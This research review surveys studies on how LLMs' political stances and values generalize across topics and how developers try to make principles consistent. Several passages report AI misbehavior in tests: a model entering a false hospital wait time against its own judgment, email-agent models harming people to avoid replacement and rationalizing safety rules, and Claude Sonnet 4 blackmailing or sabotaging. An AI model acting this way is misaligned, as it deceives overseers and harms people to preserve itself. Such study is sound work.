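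In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on left- or right-leaning answers about one topic at a time: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race or science. Right-leaning training on race, for example, also moved a model's answers on the economy.

To find out why, the researchers compared the activity of individual units inside the left-trained and right-trained versions of each model. About 4 percent of the units differed strongly whichever topic the training had covered, and under 1 percent differed only for particular topics. When the researchers copied the activity of the general units from a right-trained model into the original one, its answers moved to the right on every topic. When they copied the activity of the topic-specific units instead, mainly the answers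 on that topic moved. The models evidently had units that influenced their left-right leaning across topics, and training on one topic changed the activity of those units.

Freezing the general units during training reduced the spillover by only 20 percent on average. Spillover is a problem for a developer who wants to fix one bad answer about loans, but a model can't learn a general principle from examples unless something carries over to new subjects. The trouble here is that political leaning carried over. The researchers scored every answer as left or right, and they report no evidence that a principle such as free choice spread separately from that leaning.

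Even training with no political content can change a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two copies of a Qwen model, one trained to prefer coastal American sports teams and the other to prefer southern ones. Before training, the model rated its agreement with nine political statements very decisively. Afterwards, both copies' ratings were more spread out, and the center of some ratings shifted. The wider spread means the answers became less stable, which is different from the model taking a new political position.

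*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports a more benign result. Training a model on survey questions about one topic, such as COVID, brought its answers closer to the public's on nearly every other topic. The model may simply have learned how people's answers spread across multiple-choice options, which would help on any survey. Consistent with this explanation, training on answer letters produced no discernible change in free-form answers.

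### What a specification leaves open

A developer's specification can make a model consistent only if its principles determine how the model should respond in each case, and a large stress test suggests that they often don't.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) randomly paired values that Anthropic researchers had found in Claude's conversations, then had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. In more than 70,000 cases the models diverged sharply, with some favoring a value and others opposing it. One request was about whether an internet company should charge low-income rural customers less. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 argued strongly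 for the lower price on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

Disagreement between different companies' models is weak evidence about any one specification, because the companies train on different documents. A more useful test checks five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec, with three other models judging by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed together on 1.1 percent of a random sample of requests. That rate was 0.7 percent for the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed least and 9.7 percent for those on which they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. The requests may also be harder, and the researchers don't claim that flaws in the specification are the only cause.

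One study describes two flaws in the principles that models are meant to follow. Principles can conflict, as when a model should assume that a user means well but should also withhold information that could be dangerous. Their wording can also be open to interpretation. The study's three judges often read the same principle differently, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.42). Counting a single judge's objection as a failure raised the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed from 9.7 to 49.4 percent.

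The test compares different models on the same request, so it doesn't measure whether one model changes its principle between domains, but it does suggest how that could happen. Suppose a specification tells a model to respect people's choices and protect their wellbeing, without saying how to weigh the two. The people or models grading training examples might favor choice in examples about drugs and protection in examples about loans. Each decision would comply with the specification, but the model would learn to weigh choice and wellbeing differently in the two domains.

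### Telling the model which value to hold

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a moral profile before asking them the Political Compass questions. One version of the profile endorsed a value such as fairness, and the other rejected it. The table shows the change in average score from the rejecting version to the endorsing one. Negative numbers mean a move to the left on the economic axis and towards the libertarian end of the social axis.

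| Value | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | -6.52 | -3.89 |
| Care | -5.76 | -3.67 |
| Deontology | -1.49 | -0.68 |
| Utilitarianism | +2.35 | +1.95 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |

These effects are large on axes that run from -10 to +10, and they reach both economic and social questions, so in that sense the remedy works across domains. But every value in the table moved the models either left and libertarian or right and authoritarian. The liberty rule should instead move a model to the right on economic questions and towards the libertarian end on social ones. Yuan and colleagues used four styles of prompt for each of the seven values, and none of the 28 combinations produced that movement.

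The researchers didn't test liberty, so this doesn't prove that models can't follow it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the models treated "this person cares about fairness" as a clue to the person's politics and then answered as someone with those politics would. The largest shifts often came when the model had to choose the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with the given values, a task that encourages this kind of guess.

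The table also can't show how much an endorsement changes a model's ordinary answers, because it compares endorsing with rejecting. Most models start out on the libertarian left, so much of the difference may come from telling them to reject fairness.

Abstract theories gave less reliable results. Deontology moved the models slightly towards the libertarian end when the profile was a set of answers to moral dilemmas, and slightly the other way when it was a one-sentence description. GPT-4o rated how well the models' reasons reflected the assigned value, and in the first-person version it gave deontology 2.1 out of 5 and care 4.4. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deontology is hard to follow because it has many rules and no single aim. An instruction that spells out the liberty rule and its conditions might work better than a label, and an investigator could test this with little effort using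 the five matched cases.

An instruction has an obvious cost, which is that either the developer or the user has to choose the value.

### Letting the model reason first

Reasoning before answering raised the GPT-5.4 models' pass rates on the monotonicity test, and it may also help a model act on its own moral judgments. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral norm brings some advantage. In one, a hospital will receive a bonus and keep three jobs if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes, but the actual average is 38. The model first judged what an employee named Dana should enter. In a separate conversation, it played Dana and had to reply with a single letter.

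OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the screening. Post-training seems to determine whether a model has this gap between judgment and action. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had it, but the test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which another developer built from the same base model with different post-training.

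When the two models with the gap reasoned about the stakes before acting, they moved back towards their own judgments. But when following a written rule would harm somebody who wasn't present, reasoning still moved OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following it. Careful reasoning may therefore just make a model apply a bad rule more reliably.

The scenarios vary the kind of pressure, not the policy domain, and the options are workplace actions. In the drug and loan cases, reasoning could help a model that already accepts the liberty rule but fails to consider it when the subject is money, but it would not help a model that has learned different rules for health and finance.

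### Rewarding equal treatment

Training can target consistency directly. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from pairs of subjects that play similar roles on opposite political sides, such as socialism and capitalism. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, but when they asked it to do the same for Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered to criticize particular doctrines and practices.

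Their method, Political Consistency Training, uses two rewards. The first is for balanced tone. A judge model compares each reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, and the reward is highest when the reply falls halfway between them. The researchers multiply this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced reply that dodges the question earns little. The second reward, used on a separate set of prompts, is for direct, substantive help. Both rewards are necessary because a model trained only for balanced tone learns to hedge, and one trained only for helpfulness learns to argue whatever the user wants.

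The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on roughly 1,000 prompts and measured the results with a different judge.

| Model | Consistent tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model's score on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which uses quite different prompts, also rose from 82 to 98 percent. Training on political writing even changed the model's choices on a very different task, which measures the exchange rates between lives that Mazeika and colleagues had estimated. Before the training, the model valued lives in other racial groups well below white lives. Afterwards, the values were much closer to equal, and the same happened, to varying degrees, for religions, political orientations and public figures.

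That still treats groups equally rather than applying one principle across several policy domains. The reward for tone could even discourage a model from following a principle. A reply that argues from the liberty rule would miss the midpoint on both drugs and loans, while a reply based on no principle could land on it. Phan and colleagues found that their model's policy preferences became more centrist, and they note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily where people agree.

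The method depends on what the example replies treat as left and right, and therefore as balanced. The evaluation pairs come from American and Western politics. Every prompt is a single question, so the training may miss unequal treatment that builds up over a long conversation. Instructions alone seem to be a poor substitute for training. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, their tone became more balanced, but their helpfulness fell by about as much.

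A developer could adapt the design to principles by pairing the drug case with the loan case instead of pairing left with right. The judge would check whether the model applied its stated rule to both cases, using a list of relevant differences written in advance. Some pairs would need different verdicts, such as a loan contract that discloses its fees and one that hides them. Otherwise the model could earn full reward by always giving both cases in a pair the same verdict.

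### Giving reasons along with rules

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a long document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. *Claude's new constitution* describes how Claude uses the new document to write training conversations and rank responses. Anthropic favors giving reasons because it worries about how models generalize from narrow rules. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, may conclude that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first, and then act that way on other subjects.

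Some direct evidence indicates that reasons shape what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small Llama model on synthetic documents about different specifications, each explaining why an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. In the first copy's specification, the reason was that affordable things are better. In the second's, it was that American things are better. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed these cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

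This remedy comes closest of those discussed here to spreading one principle across domains. The examples were identical, so the stated reason must have determined what carried over. But choosing the cheaper painting is much easier than deciding whether the liberty rule covers a loan. The experiment also measured how often the model showed a preference, not whether it kept to that preference when another value conflicted with it.

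Li and colleagues also compared three specifications with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added explanations, and one added detailed subrules instead, with the same total length as the version with explanations. They tested whether models acting as company email agents would do something harmful to avoid being replaced. Models sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify the harm. Qwen 2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases with only the rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. Since subrules also helped, a developer can include both subrules and explanations.

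*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a larger model. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of tests that tempted it to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone. Training on examples of good behavior in similar situations reduced this only to 15 percent, while examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Because advising a user is different from acting as an agent, the model seems to have learned something general that applied in both settings. Both studies concern safety, and neither tested policy topics such as wages, drugs or rents.

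Anthropic admits that relying on judgment makes a model somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. It also expects its constitution for Claude to be unclear or even contradictory in places. This could make Claude inconsistent about personal choice. The constitution asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, and to attend to their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Claude could stress the right to choose when a user asks about a drug and long-term wellbeing when a user asks about a loan, and defend each answer from the text.

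### Auditing adherence

Publishing a specification lets outsiders check whether a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 84 percent on Anthropic's then-current constitution.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used longer conversations in which another model applied pressure. It broke Anthropic's document into 205 testable requirements and OpenAI's into 197. The violation rate fell from 15.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7 percent for GPT-4o to 3.6 percent for GPT-5.2. The audit can't show whether the specifications caused the decline. General improvements in training or newer models' ability to recognize a test might also explain it.

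A model can have a low overall violation rate, or a high even-handedness score, and still fail every time in one domain. An auditor would therefore need matched scenarios for health, money, work and speech, and a separate violation rate for each. But if the specification allows both answers about the loan, the auditor will still find no violation. The developer then has to decide how to weigh the two values before anyone can test whether the model complies.
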